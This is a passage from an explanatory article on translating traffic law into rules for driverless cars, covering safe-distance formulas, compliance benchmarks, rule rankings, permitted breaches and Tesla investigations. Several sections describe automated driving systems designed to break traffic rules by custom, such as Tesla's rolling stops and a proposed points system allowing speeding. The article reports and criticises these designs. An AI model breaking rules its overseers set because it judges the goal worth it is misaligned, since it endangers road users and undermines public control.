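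Finally, engineers use the formula for planning or monitoring. A planner can treat it as a hard constraint, or add a penalty that grows with how far a path falls short of the rule. For some rules it is simpler to remove a manoeuvre from the planner's options, such as overtaking in a no-overtaking zone. Planning this way relies on predicting what other vehicles will do, because a path that keeps a 26-metre gap while the vehicle in front holds its speed may break the rule if that vehicle brakes.

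A monitor compares the car's planned or actual path with the formula. If the path breaks the rule, the monitor can reject the plan, brake the car or record the breach. When it is used after a trip, it checks recorded positions and doesn't need to predict anything. Manas and colleagues describe one group that mathematically proved its checking program correct, so that no programming error could hide a violation.

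Collenette and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use their adviser in a virtual driving test, without seeing a maker's source code. They assume that the car describes its situation truthfully and reasons the same way in simulation as on the road. They concede that a regulator cannot always rely on this, and cite Volkswagen's emissions software, which behaved differently during tests.

### How far is a safe distance?

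German law requires drivers to keep a "sufficient" distance from the vehicle in front. A common rule of thumb there is to take half the speedometer reading, in kilometres per hour, as a distance in metres. At 54 km/h (15 metres a second, or about 34 mph), that gives 27 metres. A two-second gap at the same speed is 30 metres.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a more explicit method in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Its minimum gap is just long enough to prevent a collision in a defined worst case. The leading car brakes as hard as it can. The following car accelerates as hard as it can for its whole response time, and then brakes only as hard as it is certain to manage. The gap is:

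**d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2B**

Here *v* is the follower's speed, *u* is the leader's speed, *t* is the follower's response time, and *a* is the follower's greatest acceleration during that time. The follower brakes at a rate of at least *b*, and the leader at a rate of at most *B*. The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the leader's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

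Suppose both cars are doing 15 metres a second. The follower responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the leader brakes at up to 8 m/s². The follower covers 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 metres and reaches 16 metres a second before it brakes. It then needs 16² / 8 = 32 metres to stop. The leader stops in 15² / 16, or about 14.1 metres. The required gap is therefore 7.75 + 32 − 14.1, or about 25.7 metres.

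This is close to the 27 and 30 metres that the simpler rules give, but only because of the constants. Changing one at a time produces very different answers:

| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 25.7 m |
| The leader never brakes harder than 4 m/s² | 11.6 m |
| The follower always manages at least 6 m/s² | 15.0 m |
| The leader stops dead, for example by hitting a wall | 39.8 m |
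| The follower takes 1.5 seconds to respond, as a person might | 51.2 m |

Shorter gaps between cars let a road carry more traffic but raise the risk of a collision, so somebody has to decide how much risk to accept. If each car is five metres long, a lane moving at 15 metres a second carries about 3,250 cars an hour with 11.6-metre gaps, 1,760 with 25.7-metre gaps and 960 with 51.2-metre gaps. The 11.6-metre gap is safe as long as the car in front doesn't brake hard, and the people in both cars bear the risk that it will.

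The leader's braking limit also determines who is to blame. Under the model, a follower that keeps its distance and responds properly is not responsible for a crash caused by the leader stopping faster than the model assumes. If the leader hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, a follower 25.7 metres behind that brakes at 4 m/s² will run into it at about 10.6 metres a second (24 mph). In a lawsuit, a jury might ask whether a careful driver would have left more room, a question the engineer already decided for every car in the fleet by setting the limit at 8 m/s².

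Others have since built on the model. In 2019 Mohammad Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote its rules in Signal Temporal Logic so that a program could monitor compliance with them. In 2022 the engineering body IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that covers the assumptions safety models must make about other road users, such as how hard the vehicle in front might brake, but does not set values for them.

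Engineers can base the numerical thresholds in these rules on court rulings or on data about how people drive. One group covered in the survey by Manas and colleagues worked with legal experts to match its formula for "sufficient distance" to German court rulings. Another took its thresholds from large records of human driving. The second method is convenient where there are no rulings, but if most drivers follow too closely, the resulting check will accept tailgating.

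Combining the constants also involves a choice. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) includes a check for Rule 126 of the Highway Code, which concerns leaving enough room to stop. The check multiplies a base stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, the road and the vehicle. Suppose the base is 23 metres, a wet road doubles it and poor visibility multiplies it by 1.5. The check requires 46 metres, whereas applying both factors would require 69. Dagda and colleagues present their equations as their own numerical reading of the Code.

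### What resists translation

Dutch traffic law is a good test of this method's limits. The code is fairly short and seldom changes. Most of its rules are concrete, because drivers have to coordinate quickly and cannot reason from first principles at every junction. For example, one article requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see is clear, which an engineer can write as a simple inequality.

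Exceptions cause little trouble if the legislator has listed them, because a program can store the list. Dutch drivers, for example, must keep to the right as much as possible except in a motorway traffic jam or when an authorised official directs them elsewhere. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act is much harder to handle. It forbids behaviour that endangers or impedes traffic, or that may do so. It covers bad driving that no specific rule forbids, and it overrides the specific rules where following them would cause danger or obstruction. Every other rule therefore has an unwritten exception, and no programmer can list in advance all the cases to which it applies.

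The code resolves many conflicts between its own rules. Where two speed limits apply, drivers must obey the lower one. A driver must not block a junction but must stop there if a police officer says so, because another article puts officers' instructions above signs and rules. Courts have had to settle other conflicts. Anyone pulling out, reversing or changing lanes must give way to all other traffic, but the legislation does not specify how this duty fits with the ordinary rules of priority. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the duty overrides those rules, but a developer programming a car before then would have had to guess.

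Some open-textured words are hard to put a number on, even though they look simple. In the Netherlands a yellow traffic light means stop, unless the car is so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. A car doing 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second) that responds in half a second needs 39 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 m/s², and 23 metres if it brakes hard, at 6 m/s². If the light changes when the car is between 23 and 39 metres from the line, whether it may drive on depends on how hard a reasonable driver would brake. That may in turn depend on whether a lorry is close behind.

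An engineer can often avoid fully defining "reasonably" by choosing a policy that would be lawful on any plausible reading. This can fail where the law also penalises excessive caution. California's code, for example, forbids driving so slowly as to impede "the normal and reasonable movement of traffic", unless the lower speed is necessary for safe operation or to comply with the law. Police there once stopped a Google prototype that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph in such zones for safety.

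Other provisions use plain words that people apply by common sense. Dutch drivers must give way to people who move with difficulty, and must not cut across a military column or a motorised funeral procession. Most adults can recognise a funeral procession, but a perception program that lists each vehicle separately may detect eight slow cars without connecting them. Local knowledge matters too. A Dutch court once observed that unlit cyclists are not unusual after dark in a big city such as Amsterdam. Even if a developer translates the rule on bicycle lights perfectly, the car may not be programmed to allow for cyclists who break it.

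*Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) traces these difficulties to an old division in motoring law. Manufacturers follow technical rules, such as those on brake design, which are clear enough to translate easily. Drivers have vaguer duties, such as taking reasonable care, because their rules must cover unforeseen events and balance competing values. The company behind a driverless car must satisfy both sets of rules, and meeting the technical ones does not guarantee that the car will drive lawfully.

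Some duties also make less sense without a driver. Rule 161 of the Highway Code calls for effective use of mirrors, which a car with rear-facing sensors may not need. A British driver must also make sure children in the car wear their seat belts. In a driverless car, the car could stay parked until the belts are fastened, or the duty could pass to an adult passenger. Parliament would have to choose between these options, either of which a programmer could implement.

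### How well driving systems comply

In 2026 three research groups tested driving systems against explicit traffic rules. All three found systems that broke many of the rules, though some tests were much closer to real driving than others.

Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) built *TrafficSignBench*, a set of simulated tests with automatic checkers for 34 traffic signs. They took road layouts from maps of Moscow and arranged the scenes so that obeying the sign required a decision. In some, for example, the shortest route ran down a forbidden road. They tested 17 planners on 5,800 scenes and counted a run as a success only if the planner obeyed the sign and reached its destination.

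The standard planners succeeded in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. The one with the lowest score reached its destination in 73.7% of runs, the highest rate in that group, so it would have ranked first among them in a test of progress alone. But these planners had no explicit access to the rules, so their scores mostly reflect how often ordinary driving happens to comply with a sign, rather than how well a planner can follow one.

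The researchers then retrained one of the planners on successful runs by versions they had forced to obey the signs, and its success rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. To check that it was responding to the signs, they hid the signs' identities from it in a smaller set of 580 scenes. Its success rate on those scenes fell from 72.8% to 15.4%.

The retrained planner broke the sign's rule in 3.4% of its runs, but in another 24.7% it obeyed the sign and failed to reach its destination. A regulator who looked only at its 96.6% compliance rate would therefore have missed most of its failures. For one routing sign, the planner complied in every run but reached its destination in only 36% of them and had collisions in 37.5%.

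The simulator gave the retrained planner each sign's identity directly, so it never had to recognise a sign obscured by rain or a branch. Most scenes also tested only one rule, which left out the conflicts between rules that make Dutch law hard to translate.

Dagda and colleagues tested a model that drives from camera images. They trained it to imitate an automated driver in a simulator, using about 20,000 images. They then trained it further by rewarding actions that passed three checks based on the Highway Code, covering safe speed, following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists.

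After training by imitation alone, the model passed 92.9% of the checks on about 3,600 new images, but it had two serious faults. It met the safe-speed rule in only 43.6% of icy-road cases, and it failed every time it was supposed to slow down to give way. Dagda and colleagues attribute the speeding on ice to the demonstrations the model copied, which did not always comply with the rules.

Training on the explicit rules raised compliance on icy roads to 100%. The best version of the model began to slow in every case where it had to give way, and its overall pass rate was 97.6%. Compliance with the following-distance rule hardly improved, rising from 0.75 to about 0.80 on a scale from −1 (always breaks the rule) to +1 (always keeps it). The researchers think the right gap is harder to learn than a single decision to slow down because it keeps changing with the speed of the vehicle in front.

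The perfect scores may overstate how well the model followed the rules. To pass the check on giving way, it only had to start slowing down, whether or not the pedestrian then got across. A separate image-reading model selected which rules applied, both in training and in the test. If it missed a pedestrian, the rule wasn't applied and the checker recorded no violation. The icy-road result is puzzling, because the researchers describe collecting their data in clear and rainy weather. The image-reading model may have mistaken some wet roads for icy ones, in which case the 43.6% would partly reflect its errors.

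The model's decisions also had no effect on what happened next, because the researchers tested it on images they had already collected. The best version braked in 38.7% of straight-road decisions, compared with about 30% for the other two rule-trained versions. The reward did not directly include finishing the journey. On a real street, some of that extra braking might hold up the traffic behind.

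Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, came closest to real conditions. They began with the slow work of translating the law into rules, which they wanted a large language model to take over. Such a model tends to list far too many situations when asked which ones a provision covers. For example, it may link a provision that merely mentions traffic lights to junctions and pedestrian crossings as well.

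The researchers therefore split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and defined 227 tags for traffic situations, such as "T-intersection". They trained the model to match provisions to tags. A provision applies to a scene only if the scene has all of the provision's tags. The model then sorts the provision's contents into things the car must do and must not do.

They compared the results with requirements that people had written for the same scenes, scoring the overlap in wording from 0 to 1. Their method scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, while the best alternatives scored 0.36 and 0.39. This is a large improvement, but overlap in wording is a weak test of legal accuracy, because phrases such as "stop before the line" and "stop after the line" share most of their words but require different actions.

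The team then turned the method into a monitor and installed it in test vehicles at a national competition in China for driving systems from 20 research teams. In 15 scenarios, the vehicles drove on real roads while software added virtual traffic around them. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic at junctions without signals, and pedestrians at marked crossings. Seventeen of the 20 made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, such as crossing double solid yellow lines. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings.

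Jian and colleagues suspect that many of these systems represent other road users only as physical objects, with a position and a size but no record of who has priority. That would explain how a system could avoid hitting a pedestrian and still fail to give way. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by adding priority information to see whether the failures stopped.

The 20 systems came from research institutions, so the figures do not describe commercial robotaxis. The virtual road users also did little to test the vehicles' cameras and lidar. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke violations, so the results are not rates for ordinary driving, which depend on how often a vehicle meets each situation. Suppose a system fails to yield to half the pedestrians it meets at crossings. It will break the rule about 250 times in 1,000 miles in a city centre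 where it meets one every two miles, and about five times on a suburban route where it meets one every 100 miles.

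## Deciding when to break a traffic rule

Careful human drivers sometimes cross a solid line, for instance to pass a broken-down lorry. A monitor that checks only whether a car obeyed the rule on lane markings will count every illegal crossing as a fault, including these. Somebody has to decide which rules a driverless car may break, and when.

### Necessity and custom

Drivers commit a breach from necessity when obeying a rule would leave someone hurt or stuck. They may swerve over a line to miss a child, edge onto the kerb to let an ambulance through, or go round a lorry that isn't going to move. A breach by custom is one where drivers could easily obey the rule but break it because most other drivers break it. Examples include driving at 38 mph in a 30 mph zone to keep up with the traffic and rolling through a stop sign at walking pace.

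Breaking the same traffic rule may be necessary in one case and not in another. A driver who speeds for three seconds to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrives does so from necessity, at least once the overtaking has begun. A speed camera would record the same speed for a driver who was just keeping up with traffic.

Developers have sometimes blurred the difference between breaking a rule for safety and breaking it because other drivers do. Aptiv, a supplier of car technology, argues that driverless cars "must break certain rules to prioritize safety", and gives the example of a double-parked truck that forces a detour across solid lane markings. The company also wants cars to follow "common practice" where it conflicts with the traffic code. But common practice can't justify the detour, because speeding is common practice too.

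American courts accept necessity as a defence only under narrow conditions. A driver who pleads necessity admits the offence and asks the court to excuse it. D'Amato and colleagues take the conditions from Florida's standard jury instructions. The driver must reasonably have believed there was a danger, and must not have caused it intentionally. The danger must have been real and imminent, and must have threatened significant harm to a person. Breaking the law must have been the only reasonable way to avoid that harm, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm done. In a Californian case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody need bleed to death to comply with the Vehicle Code.

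Swerving round a child can meet these conditions if the other lane is clear. Passing the broken-down lorry generally does not, because waiting behind it puts nobody in imminent danger. A driver who thinks it necessary to pass may therefore be committing an offence, unless the traffic code makes an exception for obstructions. Custom is an even weaker justification than necessity. D'Amato and colleagues find nothing in the traffic code that justifies exceeding an absolute speed limit, however many people do it.

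### The law as a limit or as a price

A motion planner can treat a traffic rule as a constraint that no path may break, or it can add a penalty to any path that breaks the rule.

Gerdes and Thornton, in *Autonomes Fahren*, observe that people treat traffic rules as costs, although the rules look like constraints. Drivers choose a speed by weighing the time they save against the chance and price of a ticket. They cross into the oncoming lane to pass a double-parked vehicle, and use the hard shoulder to get round a car waiting to turn left. Google's early driverless cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other cars to stop completely, and human drivers often didn't. That people drive this way doesn't mean a machine should. Gerdes later co-wrote the article with D'Amato that treats explicit rules as constraints except when a collision is imminent.

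Suppose a lorry has stopped in the driverless car's lane, beside a solid centre line. Passing it takes six seconds in the oncoming lane, and the engineer requires another three seconds to spare before any oncoming vehicle reaches the point where the car pulls back in. If an oncoming car doing 30 mph (13.4 metres a second) is 100 metres from that point, it will get there in 7.5 seconds. That leaves only 1.5 seconds to spare, so the driverless car must stay where it is. If the oncoming car is 150 metres away, it will take 11.2 seconds, which leaves 5.2 seconds to spare, so passing is safe.

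Whether the car may use the safe gap depends on how the engineer has encoded the rule about the line. If "never cross the line" is a constraint, or outranks "make progress", the car waits until the lorry moves, and it waits indefinitely if the lorry has broken down and nobody intervenes.

Suppose the penalty is 10 points for crossing the line and 0.2 points for each second of waiting. After 50 seconds, the waiting penalty reaches 10 points, and the car crosses at the next safe gap. The engineer has to make the planner count the time already spent waiting. Otherwise, a planner that looks only ten seconds ahead would compare 2 points for waiting with 10 for crossing, and would wait every time.

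Waiting up to 50 seconds is a reasonable compromise when the car can't predict how long the lorry will stay. If the lorry's driver comes back after 20 seconds, the car incurs a penalty of 4 points and breaks no rule. If the lorry never moves, the total penalty is 20 points, twice the penalty for crossing at once. Excluding any wait for a gap, the penalty under this policy is never more than double that of the best choice.

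The penalties are the weak point, because somebody has to make them up. If the engineer also counts the delay to four vehicles queuing behind, waiting adds 1 point a second and the car crosses the line after 10 seconds instead of 50. Penalties can also let a long delay justify something unsafe. If cutting into the three-second margin added 30 points, a car that had waited 200 seconds would have accumulated enough points to both cross the line and squeeze in front of an oncoming car. The engineer can prevent this by penalising line crossing but keeping the safety margin as a constraint.

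### Ranking the rules

A rulebook ranks the rules instead of giving each one a numerical penalty, so when two conflict, the car breaks the less important one. Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed the idea in 2019. As Manas and colleagues describe it, ethical requirements such as not harming pedestrians come first, followed by traffic law and then local conventions such as taking turns where two lanes merge. The ranking also helps people understand why a car broke a rule, for example that it swerved over a line because avoiding a pedestrian ranked higher.

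A rulebook does not have to rank every rule against every other, so its writers can avoid deciding whether, for example, blocking a driveway is worse than stopping in a cycle lane. But the planner may then be left with several paths and no way to choose between them.

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) ranks every rule in a single strict order. The planner grades how badly each path breaks each rule, with 0 for a path that keeps the rule. It compares two paths on the most important rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie. In the paper's main example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in the lane third.

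| Path | Collision (0–1) | Lost progress (0–6) | Leaving the lane (0–3) | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the vehicle and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes, but doesn't return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest, but strays longest from the lane | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane behind the vehicle | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The last column shows how the method turns a ranking into a single number that an ordinary planner can minimise. A collision counts 32, each grade of lost progress counts 4, and each grade of leaving the lane counts 1. The lane rule has only three grades above zero, so leaving the lane adds at most 3, which is less than one grade of lost progress. All the lower rules together add at most 27, which is less than one collision. These weights follow from the ranking and the number of grades, so nobody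 has to tune them for a particular street.

The grades also deal with a weakness of strict ranking. Without them, a path that broke the speed limit by 0.5 km/h would always rank above one that broke it by 1 km/h, even if it was much worse on every lower-ranked rule. Halder and colleagues treat such small differences as equal and keep a separate grade for a serious breach, such as exceeding the limit by 10 km/h. Somebody still has to set the boundaries between grades.

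Choosing the order of the rules is a bigger difficulty. For a more realistic test, the researchers ranked twelve rules. They put clearing the way for an ambulance above staying in the lane, and the speed limit above keeping up with the flow of traffic. But they also put staying in the lane above both traffic flow and the schedule. With this ranking, the planner would presumably stay behind the broken-down vehicle that it passed in the first example. Both orders look sensible, and a developer might not notice the difference until a car got stuck.

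The researchers tested the planner in 1,750 simulated traffic scenes, where it took an average of 0.38 seconds to produce a plan. The usual method, which works through the rules one at a time, took 4.9 seconds and found no plan in 51.3% of the scenes. Even 0.38 seconds is longer than the 0.2-second steps in which the simulated car moved, so the planner would have to run faster on the road. It also planned only three seconds ahead. A car that needs six seconds to pass a lorry would still be in the oncoming lane at the end of its plan, with no guarantee that it could get back.

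### Writing the exceptions down

Engineers can also write exceptions into the rule. Manas and Adrian Paschke built a system with a base rule, such as "do not cross a solid line", and layers of exceptions above it, such as crossing with caution to get past a stalled vehicle. A monitor that uses these layers can report whether the car broke the rule and whether the breach was justified. After an emergency manoeuvre, the system logs the exception that applied.

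With that exception in place, the car behind the lorry would cross at the first safe gap, without waiting 50 seconds. But "stalled" is hard to define. A lorry in a queue at a red light is also stationary and blocks the lane. If the exception covers any vehicle that has stood still for 20 seconds, the car will try to overtake the whole queue. If it covers only vehicles with hazard lights flashing, the car will stay behind a delivery van whose driver forgot to switch them on. The stationary vehicle may also be a school bus letting children off, and the law allows few exceptions for passing one.

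### Who may permit a breach

A 2020 expert report for the European Commission, by Jean-François Bonnefon and others, called for careful thought about when driverless cars might be allowed to break traffic rules. It also said that, at a minimum, the cars should not increase physical harm to road users compared with conventional driving.

In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) took up that recommendation and argued that some breaches are justified. They looked at responses to a Law Commission consultation on whether a driverless car should ever mount the kerb or exceed the speed limit. The consultation drew 178 responses in all.

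Most respondents would let a car mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority would allow it at low speed for an emergency vehicle. About a third would allow it to keep traffic moving, for example when two vehicles meet in a narrow street. A minority would never allow it, because there may be children on the pavement, or people who cannot see or hear the car coming. British law already excuses a driver who proves that they left the road to save a life, put out a fire or deal with a similar emergency. There is very little case law on what counts as a similar emergency, so a programmer using the exception would have to guess.

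Some respondents thought that no emergency could justify speeding, because a manoeuvre that needs excessive speed should never have been started. That is good advice before overtaking, but it doesn't help a car that is already alongside a lorry when an oncoming driver accelerates. Others would allow a short burst of speeding, with limits such as five or ten seconds. That would be long enough for many emergencies but far too short to let a car cruise above the speed limit with the rest of the traffic.

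Reed and colleagues conclude that new rules alone can't settle such cases. They want governments, with input from citizens, to define an "ethical goal function", a mathematical statement of what society values on the road. The car would use it to compare the likely results of obeying and breaking a rule. They reject an "ethical knob" that would let passengers choose how much weight to give their own safety, because a selfish setting could lead to a pedestrian's death. Under their proposal, people whom voters can remove would choose the values. But they do not supply the function, and whoever writes it will face the same problem as the engineer who had to give a line a value of 10 points.

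D'Amato and colleagues want much less discretion. They derive their exceptions from the duty of care, and give four principles in order of priority:

- **Duty of care:** the car owes care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one person to solve a conflict with another.
- **Avoiding harm:** it may break a specific rule when that is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, no lawful manoeuvre would do so, and obeying would cause greater harm.
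- **Explicit rules:** otherwise it obeys every rule that is clear.
- **Ambiguous rules:** where a rule calls for judgement, it may choose the reading that keeps traffic moving, if the risk is reasonable.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead of a car doing 30 mph on a road with a double yellow line. The car responds in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s², so it needs 19.5 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian at about 10 mph if it only braked. If the other lane is empty, the car may swerve across the line, provided the planner predicts that it can return to its lane or reach a safe stop. If an oncoming car is close, it must brake in its own lane, even though it will hit the pedestrian, because it may not involve another person in the crash.

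This means the software doesn't have to calculate whose injuries matter more, but its decision depends heavily on what counts as a breach of duty to the oncoming driver. D'Amato and colleagues define a duty-of-care zone around the car, whose size depends on speed, road surface and what others can reasonably expect. They warn against making the zone as large as the gap in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which is meant to guarantee that no collision happens, because the car may then fail to swerve even though the oncoming driver could brake comfortably.

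The same principles give a disappointing answer for the double-parked lorry. If the code makes an exception for obstructions, the car may treat the lorry as one and pass when it is reasonably safe. Otherwise the car must wait, because no collision is imminent. D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict compliance may reduce mobility, but they think a developer who believes a rule does no good should raise it with regulators, so that the public can see the argument. That is a fair way to change a law, but it may take years, and cars would have to keep waiting until then.

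Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving offers a quicker solution by involving a remote human "technical supervisor". A car that could continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself into a minimal risk condition and suggest manoeuvres to the supervisor, who can approve one. The car must still refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people. Halder and colleagues' design has a similar step, in which a safety operator or an automatic checker must approve any deliberate breach. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

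A human supervisor can confirm that the lorry has broken down and permit the car to pass when the car finds a safe gap, but cannot approve a particular gap in time. The gap must be at least 121 metres when the manoeuvre begins, and an oncoming car 150 metres away will be closer than that in about two seconds. Nobody can study a video feed and approve the gap that quickly. For the pedestrian, the car has to act within half a second, so people must decide before the trip how it should respond.

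### Objections to permitted breaches

Reed and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a car that breaks rules becomes harder to predict. If other people expect driverless cars to stop at every red light, a car that rolls through one for a good reason may still surprise somebody. Reed and colleagues cite a study by Noah Goodall that found automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely to be struck from behind as human-driven ones.

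However, Goodall's finding doesn't clearly favour strict compliance. He suggested that the likely causes included where and when the automated vehicles stopped, or stayed stopped, at junctions. Drivers behind them may have expected a human driver to keep going. When a lorry breaks down in the street, most people expect the car behind it to go round eventually, so staying put may surprise them. Predictability is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid unusual breaches than familiar ones. The car can also make a breach easier to anticipate by slowing down and signalling first.

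Another objection is that companies will write exceptions to suit themselves. A robotaxi company earns more if its cars finish trips sooner, so it has a reason to make its software penalise waiting heavily and crossing lines lightly. The principles of D'Amato and colleagues limit this temptation, because they never allow a car to break an explicit rule to save time. Reed and colleagues would have legislators set the values instead of the company.

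Outside review would also help. Sartor and Wyner, in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), separate the car from a "validator", which plays the part of a police officer or judge. When a roadside camera reports that a car ran a red light, the car sends the validator its account of the surroundings and the reasoning that led to the breach. The validator then excuses the breach or imposes a penalty. But the account comes from the accused car, and Sartor and Wyner assume that its sensor data can be trusted. If the car wrongly detected an ambulance behind it, the validator could excuse an unjustified breach. An investigator would need independent evidence, such as the camera's recording, to detect the error.

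The third objection is that the company plans to break the law in advance. A driver who swerves to avoid a child has a second to react, and courts make allowance for that. A company decides months earlier that thousands of cars will break a rule whenever certain conditions hold, which looks more like a policy of breaking the law than a response to an emergency. The company may also struggle to show that it had no lawful alternative, since it could have sent the car down another street or asked for a change in the rule.

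Advance planning also has an advantage, because officials can examine a written policy before anyone gets hurt, which they can't do with a driver's reflexes. The objection is strongest when the situation is common and nobody is in danger. Double-parked lorries turn up every day, so a legislature can debate an exception for such cases and write it into the code. Cases where a pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead of a car are rarer and more varied, so a general permission to avoid imminent harm is easier to defend there. D'Amato and colleagues add that the car should avoid the harm even if its own earlier mistake created the danger. The pedestrian would then be unhurt, although the company might lose the defence of necessity in court because of that mistake.

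### Breaking rules because everyone does

The case for following custom is that a car can cause trouble by obeying the law when the drivers around it don't. Some respondents in the British consultation wanted driverless cars to match the speed of surrounding traffic, so that frustrated drivers would not overtake dangerously. Manas and colleagues point out that a car that never edges forward at a four-way stop may wait indefinitely, because human drivers expect some assertiveness.

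Both arguments have limits. Driving at 38 mph instead of 30 saves 25 seconds a mile, but the car carries 60% more energy into any crash. Other respondents feared that any permitted tolerance would become the real speed limit. They saw existing tolerances as a legacy of inaccurate speedometers and inattentive drivers, neither of which justifies a tolerance for a machine that measures its speed continuously. At the four-way stop, a car can stop completely and then creep forward to show that it intends to go, so it needs a small allowance for creeping but not permission to skip the stop.

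Strict compliance also gives the public more control over how cars are driven. If a council cuts a speed limit from 30 mph to 20, many human drivers will ignore the new sign, but a fleet that obeys the limit will slow down as soon as its maps or cameras pick up the change. D'Amato and colleagues see this as a reason to make driverless cars follow the traffic code even where people don't.

Some designs would give up that control. In the system that Sartor and Wyner propose, each car starts with a stock of penalty points, loses some for every confirmed violation, and becomes less likely to break rules as its stock runs down. In their example, a car would speed because the vehicles around it are going at a similar speed. This copies human drivers quite closely, including their habit of treating a fine as the price of going faster. A car with a full stock would have points to spare for speeding,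 and would lose none on roads without cameras.

Tesla has let cars on public roads break a rule that human drivers customarily break. Its Full Self-Driving software, which steers and brakes but requires a human driver to supervise, included a setting that let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. The setting worked only on roads with low speed limits when the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In February 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes that the feature had caused.

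The exception depended on the software detecting everyone at the junction, though many drivers would have seen nothing wrong with its conditions. A full stop takes a few seconds longer, but it gives the car and its supervisor more time to spot a person the car has missed. The size of the fleet also matters. If each car had passed ten such junctions a day, the fleet would have made over half a million rolling stops daily, and an error that happened once in a million stops would have occurred about every two days.

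In October 2025, NHTSA opened a larger investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with the supervised system, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a car using the system entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. NHTSA also planned to look at how the system behaved near railway crossings.

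Tesla had designed its cars to roll through stop signs, but nothing suggests that it designed them to run red lights. Some owners complained that the software failed to recognise the signal, which would make the violation an error of perception. Ranking the rules better would not help if the software hasn't detected that the light is red. An investigator therefore needs a record of what the software detected, as well as what the car did, before deciding which part of the system was at fault.

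The inquiry began as a preliminary evaluation, NHTSA's first formal stage, and could lead to a recall if the agency finds an unreasonable safety risk. The next stage is an engineering analysis. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that by spring 2026 NHTSA had moved to that stage in a separate investigation of how the system performs in glare, fog and dust. The upgrade means the agency has found enough evidence to suggest a real and significant problem, but it does not mean the agency has proved a defect.

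*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which a Model 3 killed Stephen Field, who was 82. Tesla's data showed that a driver-assistance system was engaged. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency was also reviewing a petition which claims that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The agency put the number of affected vehicles at about 1,000. The claim is unproven, but if it is true, investigators will have to find out whether the cars missed the signs, misjudged when the lower limit applied, or followed the speed of surrounding traffic.

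### Why written exceptions run out

All these methods require somebody to write down a penalty, a ranking or a list of exceptions in advance. Economists have long studied a similar problem in contracts. Two companies that sign a ten-year supply agreement can't foresee every strike, flood and change in prices, and describing every one they can foresee would cost too much. Their contract is therefore incomplete, and following it exactly will sometimes produce a result that neither side wanted.

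Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, applied this idea to machines in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people actually want. They argue that the goals people give to machines are incomplete in the same way as contracts, because designers can't specify the right behaviour for every situation. Contracts between people still work because courts, customs and shared norms supply the missing terms. A machine with only its written goal lacks this support. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to build systems that can fill gaps as people do, by working out what the surrounding community would expect.

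Traffic codes depend on the same kind of support from police, judges and drivers. A company that turns a traffic rule into a constraint copies the text without that support.

Writing more exceptions is of limited help, because several rules can conflict at once. Twelve rules can be broken in 4,095 combinations, and the right answer for each may vary with the weather, the road and the people nearby. Halder and colleagues consider it often intractable to list such cases beforehand, which is one reason they prefer a ranking. A single ranking gives an answer for every combination, but nobody has checked that each answer is good. For example, the ranking that lets a car pass a broken-down lorry would also let it overtake a funeral procession that has stopped outside a church.

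For this reason, Sartor and Wyner deliberately leave their rules open-ended, with a general term for "abnormal" situations that either a listed exception or the car's own justification can satisfy. The validator judges the justification afterwards, much as a court would judge a human driver's, and the written rules can grow as new cases arrive. But the car must first recognise on its own that a situation is abnormal. Reed and colleagues doubt that training on examples will teach it to do this, because dangerous situations are rare and no collection of examples covers them all.

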